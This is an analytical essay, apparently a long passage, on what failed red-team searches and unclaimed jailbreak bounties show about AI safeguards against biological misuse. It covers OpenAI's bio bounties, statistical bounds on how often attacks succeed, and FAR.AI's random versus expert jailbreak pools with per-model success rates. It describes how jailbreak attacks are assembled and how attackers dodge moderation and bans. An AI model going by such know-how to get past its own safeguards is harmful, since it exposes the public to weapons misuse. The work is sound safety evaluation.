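Access and feedback can make a large difference. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations a special connection to the model, showed them the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and told them immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary users see none of this. Many of the testers could also build on what they had learned from working on earlier OpenAI models. AISI had even closer contact with OpenAI when it tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI built custom configurations for it, and the two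 teams met about once a week. If testers with this much help fail, an outsider starting from nothing will probably find the same attacks harder.

Account bans can also make misuse harder for attackers than for red-teamers. OpenAI expects frequent refusals or bans to slow down anyone who needs help with many steps of making a biological weapon. If red-teamers can keep using accounts that the company would otherwise ban, their tests don't measure this protection. Bans protect less if a banned attacker can easily get another account.

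Attackers have more time than the red-teamers did. The four organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI published the system card on 9 July, just over five weeks later. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, and they can wait for better tools, including newer AI models to help with the search. OpenAI's 700,000 hours of computing are probably beyond most criminal groups today, but an equivalent search is likely to become cheaper.

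Even if most attackers are novices, this is less reassuring when attackers can share jailbreaks. A novice working alone may well fail to find a universal jailbreak where professionals failed, but a novice who finds the right forum can copy one. The skill that matters is then that of the best person willing to post there. The developer can also read the forum and block the method, so the novice's chances depend partly on how long a shared jailbreak keeps working.

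The combined effect of these differences depends on which attacker the red-teamers are being compared with. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes several, from moderately skilled people with few resources to mid-tier nation states. If the four organisations had found nothing, that would have been fairly strong evidence that a small group working alone would fail too, since it would have had less skill and much less information. It would have been weaker evidence about a state, which could hire similar specialists and keep them at work for a year.

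### What an unclaimed reward can show

A bounty seems to avoid the problem of choosing an attacker, because it invites anyone who thinks they can succeed. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, gives the economic argument. He defines the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A company can put a lower limit on this cost as follows:

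1. It offers a fixed reward for every distinct vulnerability that anyone reports.
2. Anyone who expects to find one for less than the reward has a reason to look. They also have a reason to report it to the company rather than sell it to a criminal who offers less.
3. The company pays for each vulnerability, repairs it and keeps the offer open.
4. When the reports stop, the company can claim that breaking the system costs at least as much as the reward.

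The argument is attractive because nobody has to measure hours or skill. People who know their own abilities decide whether the search is worth their time. But the argument holds only if they know about the bounty, expect to be paid and have no better use for what they find.

The first condition is about who can take part. Schechter wanted companies to encourage anyone with the talent to try, since a reward gives skilled people no reason to share what they know if they never hear of it or cannot claim it.

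Searchers may doubt that they will be paid, because a company could wrongly claim that it already knew about a flaw, or play down its severity. Ozment builds on Schechter's idea but relies on a trusted third party to check reports and pay for them, and suggests that it hold the promised money in advance. Competition also reduces the payment each searcher can expect. If 20 equally good teams compete for a $25,000 prize that only the first to succeed will get, each has at most a one-in-20 chance of winning, so a team that cares only about money should stop after spending $1,250 worth of time. Together, the teams would spend at most $25,000 worth of time, or 250 hours at $100 an hour. Unless people also search for enjoyment or reputation, an unclaimed prize of that size shows no more about the safeguards than a few weeks of unsuccessful paid work by a small team would.

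The third condition fails when the finder gains more by not reporting the flaw. Ozment notes that this happens if the finder would rather exploit the flaw, or if the black market pays more than the reward. He assumes that criminals are rational and want money, which may be reasonable for theft. But a person who wants to cause mass deaths would not trade a working jailbreak for $25,000. Schechter's argument can still hold if enough law-abiding people have the same abilities as the attacker, because one of them would probably find the same jailbreak and claim the reward. It fails if the attacker knows something that none of them do.

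Software companies can usually fix a flaw once they know about it, but AI developers have more trouble telling whether fixing a jailbreak has removed the underlying weakness or only one way to exploit it. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported for GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Reports may stop because people lose interest in searching, long before all the jailbreaks have been found.

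Even a sound lower limit on the cost of breaking a system can mislead if attackers can spread that cost. Schechter says a system that costs at least $1,000 to break should be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, provided the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. If a universal jailbreak costs $25,000 to find and 1,000 people share it, the cost per person is $25. A developer should therefore compare the reward with the total harm that everyone who obtained the jailbreak could do.

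### Schneier's objection to contests

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier rejected contests as a way of demonstrating security in a 1998 essay, *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*. He argued that they are usually unfair because their rules deny entrants information or methods that a real adversary would have. Nobody controls the analysis, so an unbroken product may have had ten experts working on it or none. The prizes are seldom large enough to pay for the work of a serious attempt, so the best people have little reason to enter.

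A well-designed bounty can answer much of this. The organisers can deal with unfairness by testing the product that people use and giving entrants more information than an attacker would have, as OpenAI did for its private testers. They can also find out who took part. Ozment suggests giving testers a small benefit for registering with the third party, because a software company otherwise can't tell how many people are looking. AI developers can find this out more easily, since entrants normally send every attempt through the developer's own systems.

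Payment is harder to get right. Ozment recommends starting with a high reward to draw people in and committing to a minimum duration or total payout, so that testers can count on some return for the time they spend learning the product. He also recommends giving finders public credit. For jailbreaks, a developer could pay for partial progress or pay skilled people by the hour. However, no design can force the best attackers to enter, and a developer whose records show that no experts took part still can't tell what those experts would have found.

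### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards. The first was OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), and a bounty for GPT-5 followed two months later on nearly the same terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) changed several of those terms. Its testing window was three months, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was turning the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme that would cover GPT-5.6 and later models.

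| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | From 29 July 2025 | From 16 September 2025 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 |
| Questions | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| First universal jailbreak | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| First team to answer everything with several jailbreaks | $10,000 | $10,000 | No set prize |
| Partial success | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion |
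| Entrants | Invited, or accepted after applying | Invited, or accepted after applying | Invited, or accepted after applying |
| Non-disclosure | All prompts, outputs, findings and communications | The same | The same |

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI cut the number of questions an entrant had to clear from ten to five. Five should be easier to clear than ten of the same difficulty, so a failure to claim the prize would be somewhat stronger evidence that the safeguards work. But the bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI coding application, and OpenAI's enforcement against suspicious accounts varies between products, so the result would not automatically apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI also dropped the fixed prize for using several jailbreaks to get every question answered, which gave entrants who could do that less reason to try.

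The bounty terms for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 required the winning prompt to work without setting off moderation, a condition missing from the terms for ChatGPT agent. This condition makes sense if OpenAI acts quickly on what its moderation flags. If it acts slowly, a real attacker could collect the answers before losing the account, and that would not count as a break under the bounty terms.

These bounties would not meet Schechter's conditions even if nobody claimed the $25,000. OpenAI announced the offer publicly, but only people it accepted could take part. Applicants for the GPT-5 bounty had to submit their affiliation, a short track record and a 150-word plan. A talented outsider like the Melbourne lawyer might not have looked convincing on such a form before becoming known through a public contest. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that the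 company's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, so anyone OpenAI turned away had no other advertised reward to claim from it.

OpenAI has a good reason to be selective, since an open bounty would pay strangers to extract dangerous biological information, and some might keep it. Schechter's method needs the widest possible pool of searchers, which is much safer when they are looking for software bugs than for help with weapons. Maillart and colleagues warn that selecting participants for private programmes is costly and shrinks the pool. A developer may decide that the added safety is worth a smaller pool, but it then has evidence only about the people it let in.

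The non-disclosure terms also weaken the incentive for those people. Entrants cannot build a public reputation on what they find, which Ozment regarded as a useful supplement to money. And because only the first universal jailbreak earns the full reward, entrants have to consider that it may already have been claimed, unless OpenAI tells them whether anyone has won.

OpenAI does not appear to have published results from any of these bounties. In October 2026, its page for the ongoing programme still listed no winners, hours or number of entrants. The safeguards section of the GPT-5.6 system card describes the company's other jailbreak testing in some detail but gives no bounty results.

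This silence is almost no evidence either way. OpenAI would have published nothing if every entrant failed, and it might also have published nothing if someone succeeded and it quietly fixed the weakness. Perhaps hardly anyone made a serious attempt. The entrants know more, but the terms stop them from talking about it. The silence could be a slightly bad sign, since a developer with a flattering result might have advertised it, as Anthropic did, but it could just as well reflect a general policy of keeping biological testing private. The increase to $50,000 is also ambiguous. Schechter proposed raising a reward until someone claims it, so the increase could mean that nobody had, but OpenAI was also about to apply the bounty to a more capable model.

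OpenAI could settle most of this without describing any attacks by publishing how many people it accepted, how many made a serious attempt, how long they spent, the most questions any one jailbreak cleared, and whether anyone won the top reward. If it considers those figures too sensitive to publish, it could let an independent body such as AISI check them and confirm whether the search failed.

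## Calculating what an unsuccessful search supports

Once a developer has shown that a search really failed, and has disclosed who searched and for how long, a reader can calculate how much the failure should change their mind. One calculation gives the probability that a universal jailbreak exists, and another gives the effort an attacker would probably need to find one. Both calculations are short, but they need numbers that the search doesn't provide.

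### The probability that a jailbreak exists

Let p be the probability that a reader gave to the existence of a universal jailbreak before the search, known as the prior. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that this search would have found and recorded a jailbreak if one existed. A search can end with nothing in two ways:

1. A jailbreak exists and the search misses it. The chance of this is p(1 − d).
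2. No jailbreak exists, so there is nothing to find. The chance of this is 1 − p.

These add up to 1 − pd, the total chance of a failed search. After a failure, the probability that a jailbreak exists is the share of that total due to misses, or p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

| Prior (p) | Detection probability (d) | Probability after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36/0.46 = 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.045/0.145 = 0.31 |
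| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.0495/0.0595 = 0.83 |

A failed search multiplies the odds that a jailbreak exists by 1 − d, where d is the probability that the search would have found an existing jailbreak. If d is 0.95, the odds fall by a factor of 20. A reader who began at 9 to 1 in favour of a jailbreak would move to about 2 to 1 against, while a reader who began at 99 to 1 in favour would still be at about 5 to 1 in favour. The second reader would reach even odds only if d were about 0.99. A prior of 0.99 is not unreasonable, since AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The record of earlier claims is the natural place to look for a better prior.

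Estimating d is harder. One method comes from search theory, which planners use to look for lost ships and aircraft. The planner divides the area into cells and estimates the probability that each cell holds the object and the probability that the effort spent there would detect it if the object were there. Multiplying the two probabilities for each cell and adding up the results gives d.

For jailbreaks, the cells would be families of attack. If a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that any universal jailbreak belongs to a family the red team tried, and a 90% chance that the team would have found it if so, then d is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. More hours on the same families could raise d to 0.70 at most. A reader who was initially 90% confident that a universal jailbreak existed would therefore remain at least 73% confident, however long the team searched those families without finding one.

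The detection probability also depends on how many jailbreaks there are. If a search has an independent 30% chance of finding each one, it has a 30% chance of succeeding when only one exists and an 83% chance when there are five. A failed search is therefore fairly good evidence against several findable jailbreaks but poor evidence against a single one.

### How silence misled the search for Air France 447

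Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard, and searchers took almost two years to find the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they mapped its probable location for the French accident investigators. Their account shows that a search can fail because of a fault the searchers can't see.

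The aircraft carried two flight recorders, each with a beacon that should have emitted a sound signal on contact with water. Two ships listened for 31 days along the intended flight path and heard nothing. The investigators then had a team scan the sea floor with sonar further south, where the ships had not searched. In 2010 other teams scanned a zone oceanographers had calculated from the drift of bodies and debris, and they also found nothing.

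When Stone and colleagues took over the analysis, they had to decide how much weight to give the silence. They worked out the detection probability as follows:

1. They put the chance of the sensors picking up a working beacon within 1,730 metres at 0.9. The calculation had given at least that, but they capped it because manufacturers' and operators' estimates tend to be optimistic.
2. From earlier crashes, they put the chance that a beacon survived at 0.8.
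3. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of hearing at least one. If whatever destroyed one would also destroy the other, the chance was only 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.
4. They gave the independent case a weight of a quarter and the dependent case three quarters, which gave 0.77.

They therefore multiplied the probability of every location within range of the ships' tracks by 0.23. Because they doubted the beacons, they also drew a second map assuming that neither had worked. The next search began near the centre of the circle of possible locations and found the wreck within a week, in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. A recovered beacon produced no signal when the investigators connected it to a fully charged battery.

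If both beacons were dead, as Stone and colleagues believe, the ships could not have heard them, and the right multiplier was 1. Using 0.23 instead made the true location look less than a quarter as likely as it should have, relative to places the ships had never covered. The estimated detection probability of 0.77 wasn't careless, since it allowed for a miss in almost a quarter of cases, but it was badly wrong for this search.

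Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observes that the wreck would not have been found if the analysts had ruled out the area already searched. Ruling it out would mean setting d to 1 in the formula, which makes the probability zero regardless of what anyone learns later. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, agreed that the ships had covered the site and thought they would very probably have heard the beacons if the beacons had been working. Covering the site thoroughly did not help because there was no signal to hear.

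A jailbreak search can miss successful attacks in the same way. The grader may reject a certain kind of successful answer, or the red team may have tested a stricter version of the safeguards than the one users face. A second search adds little evidence if it shares the fault. If two independent searches, each with a detection probability of 0.6, found nothing, a reader's estimate that a jailbreak exists would fall from 90% to 59%. If the second search can only repeat what the first did, the estimate should stay at 78%, its value after the first search.

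Analysts can allow for faults that they can't name. Surface searchers took almost six days to find any debris from flight 447, which surprised Stone and colleagues. They allowed a 0.7 chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. This limited the detection probability to 0.3, even in places where a working search would have been certain to find something.

Suppose a reader gives a red-team exercise a detection probability of 0.95 if it worked properly, but allows a 20% chance that a fault prevented it from finding anything. The overall detection probability is then 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76, and a reader who began at 90% ends at 68% instead of 31%. The unsuccessful search also raises the probability of such a fault from 20% to 63%, because a working search would find nothing only 14.5% of the time, while a faulty one would always find nothing. Stone and colleagues wrote that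 they should have treated their own doubts this way, by calculating the probabilities of the wreck's location and the beacons' failure together.

### Effort to first break

The probability that a jailbreak exists is of limited use in deciding whether to release a model, because a jailbreak that takes a skilled team ten years to find counts the same as one that takes an afternoon. If the developer wants attacks to require a lot of effort, the better quantity is the effort to first break, which is how much work a given kind of attacker does before the first success.

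Engineers describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails, but a computer system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) therefore uses the attacker's effort in place of time to measure security. Its "security function" is the probability that an attacker who has spent a given amount of effort has still not broken in. Effort has to cover money, elapsed time, experience and ability, as well as anything the attacker learns by practising on another system.

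After a failed search, the red team knows only that its own effort to first break is greater than what it spent, as with FAR.AI's "above $14,200". This is a right-censored measurement, because it stopped before a break occurred. Drawing a conclusion about future attacks from it requires an assumption about how the chance of success changes as effort grows.

The simplest assumption is a constant rate. Every hour of searching has the same small chance of success, λ, whatever happened in the hours before. The probability of finding nothing in T hours is then e^(−λT), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. An upper limit on the rate follows in three steps:

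1. Ask how high the rate could be before a failure this long would happen less than 5% of the time.
2. Set e^(−λT) equal to 0.05, which gives λT = 3.0.
3. Divide by T. The 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/T.

Doctors use the same rule for counts. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) described it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a reminder to surgeons who were claiming zero complications. If none of n patients has a complication, and n is above 30, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 3/n. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can therefore rule out a death rate above about 1%, but not one of 0.5%.

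Anthropic gave a figure of 3,000 hours for its first classifier trial, which puts the limit at one break per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand people who each tried for ten hours, or 10,000 hours in total, would find ten breaks on average. An unsuccessful 3,000-hour search can't rule this out, even if every assumption behind the calculation is true.

The true rate could be far below the upper limit, so the limit should not be treated as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire when used in further calculations. At the limit of one break per 1,000 hours, attackers who spend 10,000 hours would have only a 0.005% chance of failing. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) discuss a Bayesian formula in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* that starts by treating all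 rates as equally likely. After T hours without a break, it puts the chance of getting through a further t hours without one at T/(T + t). After a failed search of 3,000 hours, the chance of no break in the next 10,000 is therefore 23%. The starting assumption is debatable, but the formula at least averages over the possible rates instead of assuming one of the worst.

### Whether the rate is constant

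Littlewood and colleagues suggest that attackers, unlike machines that break down at random, might succeed less often over time if they try their most promising ideas first, or more often if they learn about the system's weaknesses from failed attempts, their own or other people's. The two effects might roughly cancel out, which would make a constant success rate a fair approximation, but in 1993 nobody had the data to tell.

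A rising rate matters more to a developer, because attackers may keep searching after the red team stops. Suppose one team searches for 3,000 hours and its rate climbs steadily from zero as it learns. The same 5% rule now allows a rate as high as one break per 500 hours by the end of the search. In another 3,000 hours, the team could expect up to nine breaks, compared with three under a constant rate.

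Littlewood's group and researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden set out to collect the missing data. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reports a pilot experiment in which final-year computer engineering students attacked a network of 22 workstations that other people were using as normal. The students had ordinary user accounts and reported what they did. The researchers tried to choose attackers of similar expertise because they found it hard to include expertise in a measure of effort.

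Later work from Chalmers gave some support for a constant rate. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases:

- In the learning phase, attackers are getting to know the system and seldom succeed. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), puts any breach at this stage down mostly to luck.
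- In the standard attack phase, they succeed much more often. The times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, which is the pattern that a constant rate produces.
- In the innovative attack phase, they have to invent new methods, and the chance of success is small again.

The constant rate thus applied only to the middle, productive phase, and the experiments supplied data on that phase because the attackers kept breaking in. A red team that finds nothing may never have had a productive phase. Some members may have spent their hours learning, while others may have run through the known methods quickly and spent the rest of their time trying to invent new ones, the kind of searching the experiments describe least well.

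The learning phase alone can raise the limit considerably. If 300 people spend ten hours each and need the first six to learn the system, only 1,200 of the 3,000 hours count, and the limit rises from one break per 1,000 hours to one per 400.

### Unequal skill

The 3/T limit gives every person's hour of effort the same weight. Littlewood and colleagues noted that if attackers are alike, independent and successful purely at random, the probability of no breach depends only on their total effort, so many small attacks are equivalent to a few large ones. They doubted that this equivalence was reasonable.

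Suppose that only a few of the red-teamers were capable of finding a universal jailbreak, and that they supplied 150 of the 3,000 hours. The other 2,850 hours could not have produced a break, so they are not evidence of what capable people can do. The limit that applies to a capable attacker is therefore 3/150, or one break per 50 hours, which is 20 times the limit calculated from the published total.

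In practice, skill varies by degrees. A model can represent this by assigning each person a constant rate of success drawn from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. The distribution's shape parameter controls how uneven people are, and a number of hours, which statisticians call the rate parameter, sets the scale. With a shape of 0.01 and 10 hours, the average rate is 0.01/10, or one break per 1,000 hours, the same as the limit above. But skill is so unevenly spread that only about 4% of people have a rate above the average.

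With these settings, the chance that one person finds nothing in h hours is (10/(10 + h))^0.01. For a group whose members each spend h hours, it is that number multiplied by itself once for each member. The same 3,000 hours then give very different results depending on how the developer divides them:

| Division of 3,000 hours | Chance of no find | 95% upper limit on the average rate |
|---|---|---|
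| Everyone equally skilled | 5% | One break per 1,000 hours |
| 300 people, 10 hours each | 12.5% | One per 690 hours |
| 30 people, 100 hours each | 49% | One per 240 hours |
| One person, 3,000 hours | 94% | One per 19 hours |

The last column is calculated by raising the shape, with the 10 hours fixed, until the chance of finding nothing drops to 5%. It shows what each search could rule out about the population the searchers came from. One person's 3,000 hours rule out very little, because that person was probably among the many who would never have found anything. The failure is mostly evidence about the searcher, since under this model someone who has failed for 3,000 hours can expect one break per 301,000 hours from then on, while a new searcher from the same population still averages one per 1,000.

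The settings are invented for illustration, and nobody appears to have measured how widely people vary in their ability to find universal jailbreaks. With less extreme differences in ability, the results in the rows would be closer together. The model also leaves out the benefit of persistence, so it doesn't show that the largest possible crowd is always best.

### A worst case for the weaknesses that remain

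Developers usually repair the weaknesses that red-teamers report, and a different result from software engineering covers what remains after a period of testing and repair. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found an upper limit that needs no information about how easy each fault is to find. Applied to weaknesses in a safeguard, their argument runs as follows:

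1. A weakness that searchers would find at a rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λT) of surviving T hours of searching.
2. If it survives, it goes on producing breaks at rate λ. If it doesn't, someone has repaired it and it produces none. On average, it contributes λe^(−λT).
3. A weakness that is very easy to find contributes little, because it has almost certainly gone. One that is very hard to find also contributes little, because attackers will seldom find it either. The contribution is greatest in between, at λ = 1/T.
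4. At that rate, the contribution is 1/(eT). If there were N weaknesses to begin with, their expected total rate after the search is at most N/(eT).

With ten weaknesses and 3,000 hours of searching, the limit is 10/(2.718 × 3,000), or about one break per 815 hours. If all ten weaknesses are at the worst-case level of difficulty for the next 3,000 hours of attack, the later paper's formula gives only a 6% chance that those hours pass without a break.

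The result is easy to misapply to a failed search. Bishop and Bloomfield describe it as a prediction that a developer can make before testing, so it averages over cases in which testers find a weakness and cases in which they miss it. With one weakness at the worst-case rate, there is a 37% chance that it survives testing and a 63% chance that it has been found and fixed. If the red team found nothing, the developer has made no repairs, and any weakness present at the start remains.

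The same algebra gives a limit for that situation if all the weaknesses are treated together as having one unknown total rate. Let q be the probability that a reader gave, before the search, to finding nothing. If a search of T hours then finds nothing, the expected rate is at most 1/(eTq). For a search of 3,000 hours, this limit is one break per 4,080 hours if the reader thought the search was as likely to fail as to succeed, and one per 408 hours if the reader gave failure only a 5% chance. The limit is weaker when failure was unexpected because the reader began by thinking that breaks were common.

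Bishop and Bloomfield's limit also assumes that one report is enough to remove a weakness. If the developer needs several reports to fix each weakness, the limit rises in proportion to that number. With three reports per repair, ten weaknesses and 3,000 hours of searching, the limit is one break per 272 hours. This adjustment is likely to matter for jailbreaks, because a developer may block the reported prompt and leave the underlying weakness in place.

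Finally, the calculation requires an estimate of N. Software engineers can estimate the number of faults in a program from its length, among other things. Nobody has a comparable method for universal jailbreaks, and it isn't obvious how to count them, since two prompts may exploit the same weakness or different ones. In Bishop and Bloomfield's test on a set of programs with 31 known faults, most times to failure were longer than the predicted limit. But the researchers already knew N, and they tested the programs with random inputs from a stable distribution.

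### Which assumptions an adversarial search breaks

| Result | What it assumes | What an adversarial search breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Update on existence, p(1 − d)/(1 − pd) | A sound prior, and a detection probability that allows for blind spots | The formula still holds, but nobody can measure d for attacks that nobody has thought of |
| 3/T limit | A constant rate, interchangeable hours, a grader that catches every break, and attackers who search as the red team did | The constant rate, the interchangeable hours and the likeness to attackers |
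| Gamma model of skill | A constant rate for each person, independent searchers, a known spread of skill, and attackers from the same population | Constant rates and independence, because people learn and copy each other's methods, and probably the shared population |
| N/(eT) limit | A known number of separate weaknesses, each with a fixed rate, immediate repairs that leave the other rates unchanged, and attackers who search as the red team did | The fixed rates, the clean repairs and the likeness to attackers; N is also unknown |

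Most of these results hold only if attackers search the way the red team did. Reliability engineers can often meet the equivalent condition by making their tests match actual use. Bishop and Povyakalo explain in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* that the number of tests for each class of input should be proportional to how often that class occurs in use, and they derive a correction for when it isn't. To apply this correction, a developer would need to know the attackers' mix of methods, but Littlewood and colleagues argue that in security this mix is never fixed. Attackers abandon a line of attack once it seems exhausted, and they may devise methods that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start.

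An attacker can also choose a method because the red team neglected it. Suppose red-teamers spread 3,000 hours evenly over ten methods and find nothing. For attackers who spread their time the same way, the upper limit is one break per 1,000 hours. But each method received only 300 hours, so an attacker who concentrates on the weakest one could be finding breaks as often as every 100 hours. If the attacker uses an eleventh method, the 3,000 hours set no limit.

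## Testing the calculation where attackers choose their attempts

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests make it possible to check how far a limit calculated from random attempts falls short when attackers choose their attempts. In June and July 2026, the organisation ran randomly assembled and expert-assembled attacks against the same models, using the same requests and grader. Both kinds of attack succeeded on two models, so their success rates can be compared. Both failed on two others, whose developers would most like to cite such a limit.

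### How FAR.AI searched

The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities. An attack combines several blocks, and there are more than 100 million valid combinations. *AI Security Leaderboard* describes two much smaller pools:

- **Random pool.** Software assembled 1,000 attacks. It spread them evenly over 23 core strategies and chose the other blocks at random.
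- **Expert pool.** One experienced red-teamer assembled 500 attacks, with the same even spread over the core strategies, but chose the other blocks by experience of what tends to work.

FAR.AI ran both pools against each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, it filtered the attacks in three stages:

1. Each attack faced eight harmful requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four.
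2. Attacks that passed in a domain faced 24 new requests there and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 of the domain's requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

Without the filter, trying 1,500 attacks on 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts on each model, compared with 60,000 for the first stage. The filter should discard few real jailbreaks, because an attack that the grader would pass on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of clearing the first stage.

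| Model | Random pool (1,000) | Expert pool (500) | Expert rate divided by random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

### What a thousand random failures limit

Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, which gives a usual 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 2.8% for the success rate. That is a good estimate for randomly assembled attacks, but the expert's rate was 46%, about 16 times the top of the interval. The sample size and arithmetic were fine. Another 10,000 random attacks would only have given a more precise estimate of the success rate for random attacks.

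The same applies to the models that withstood the random attacks. On Fable 5, 1,000 random attacks failed, so by the 3/n rule the 95% upper limit on the share of such attacks that work is 0.3%. That limit covers only attacks assembled the way FAR.AI assembled them. Even within the toolkit, 0.3% of the 100 million combinations could be 300,000 working jailbreaks. If the expert's choices multiplied the success rate by 26 on Fable 5, as they did on Gemini, a 0.3% success rate for random attacks would mean that nearly 8% of the expert's attacks worked.

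FAR.AI can rule that out because the expert's 500 attacks also failed, which limits the expert's own success rate to about 0.6%. Those failures are probably better evidence than the 1,000 random ones. If the expert's advantage on the two weaker models carried over, 500 expert failures would be as strong evidence as 6,000 to 13,000 random failures. But the advantage may not carry over, because the expert relied on experience of what usually works, which could be a poor guide to a model that blocks the usual attacks.

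The expert pool came from one person, so it gives little evidence of how much experts differ. That person had to spread the attacks evenly over the core strategies instead of concentrating on the best ones, and the attacks were not tailored to any model or domain. FAR.AI expects that tailoring would have found even more universal jailbreaks on the weaker models.

The attacks also weren't independent of each other. In the random pool, about 43 attacks shared each core strategy. If attacks with the same core strategy tend to succeed or fail together, 1,000 failures contain much less information than 1,000 independent trials. If they always do, the failures amount to 23 trials, and the upper limit on the share of comparable strategies that work rises from 0.3% to 12%.

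FAR.AI offers one reason to take random search more seriously. On Grok and Gemini, random and expert attacks nearly always did best in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and domain. FAR.AI concludes that the expert developed stronger attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. If so, random search can locate a model's weaknesses with little effort, though it badly underestimates their severity. But all ten combinations come from the two models whose safeguards failed, so they don't show whether an expert would find weaknesses in a model where random search finds none.

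### What the $14,200 limit means

FAR.AI converts its results into dollars by modelling an attacker who works through the random pool one candidate at a time. The expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak is the product of four quantities:

1. **The average price of an attempt**, based on the text processed and the model's prices.
2. **The attempts spent on each candidate.** The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and gives those that pass a fuller test, for a total of 103. FAR.AI chose 103 so that the test could usually tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.
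3. **The number of candidates tried before one works.** This is the size of the pool divided by the number of working jailbreaks in it, after some adjustment for candidates that might fail the tests.
4. **A correction for near-duplicates.** Ten versions of one idea are harder to stumble on than ten different ideas, so duplicates raise the cost.

If no candidate works, the third quantity is infinite, so FAR.AI replaces the number of working jailbreaks with 3.0, the constant from the 3/n rule. The attacker can then expect to try 1,000/3, or about 334, candidates.

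The result is a limit on the average cost, but the leaderboard report presents it as a minimum, with 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k" if a universal jailbreak exists. Some attackers get lucky. If one candidate in 334 works, the chance of success for a given budget is as follows:

| Budget | Share of the expected cost | Chance of finding a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
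| $1,420 | One tenth | 10% |
| $7,100 | Half | 39% |
| $14,200 | All of it | 63% |
| $42,600 | Three times | 95% |

Twenty attackers with $1,420 each would together have an 86% chance of at least one success. A developer worried about many small attackers should therefore not treat $14,200 as the minimum an attacker must spend to succeed. The true success rate could also be far below one in 334, which would make all of these chances overestimates.

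### Trying to reproduce the figure

The $14,200 limit is hard to reproduce from FAR.AI's formula. The report gives the same limit for an attacker who screens candidates first and for one who puts every candidate through the full test. On a model where almost nothing passes the screen, the two should differ by a factor of about 13:

| Attacker | Attempts per candidate | Attempts for 334 candidates | Price per attempt needed to reach $14,200 |
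|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every candidate | 103 | About 34,400 | $0.41 |
| Screens first | Little more than 8 | About 2,670 | Up to $5.32 |

These figures leave out the duplicate correction, which has no clear value when there are no successes to compare.

FAR.AI also varied the size of the screen from one request to 30. The cost for an attacker who screens should have risen steeply, but the limit stayed between $13,900 and $14,200. This would make sense if the calculation assumed nearly every candidate passed the screen and went on to the full test. Presumably very few did on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attempt costs $0.41, the formula gives a limit of roughly $1,100 for an attacker who screens.

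A second gap is that the formula doesn't explain why so many of the limits match. It uses each model's own average price per attempt, yet the limit is $14,200 in all five domains on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and in biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It seems unlikely that four models from four companies would have almost the same average price, particularly because they refuse in different ways. When FAR.AI sent its requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's outer filters blocked all of them before the model produced anything, while GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked only about 1.4% of the chemical ones. Blocked attempts should normally be cheaper. FAR.AI may have applied one common ceiling to every empty result, but its formula doesn't include one.

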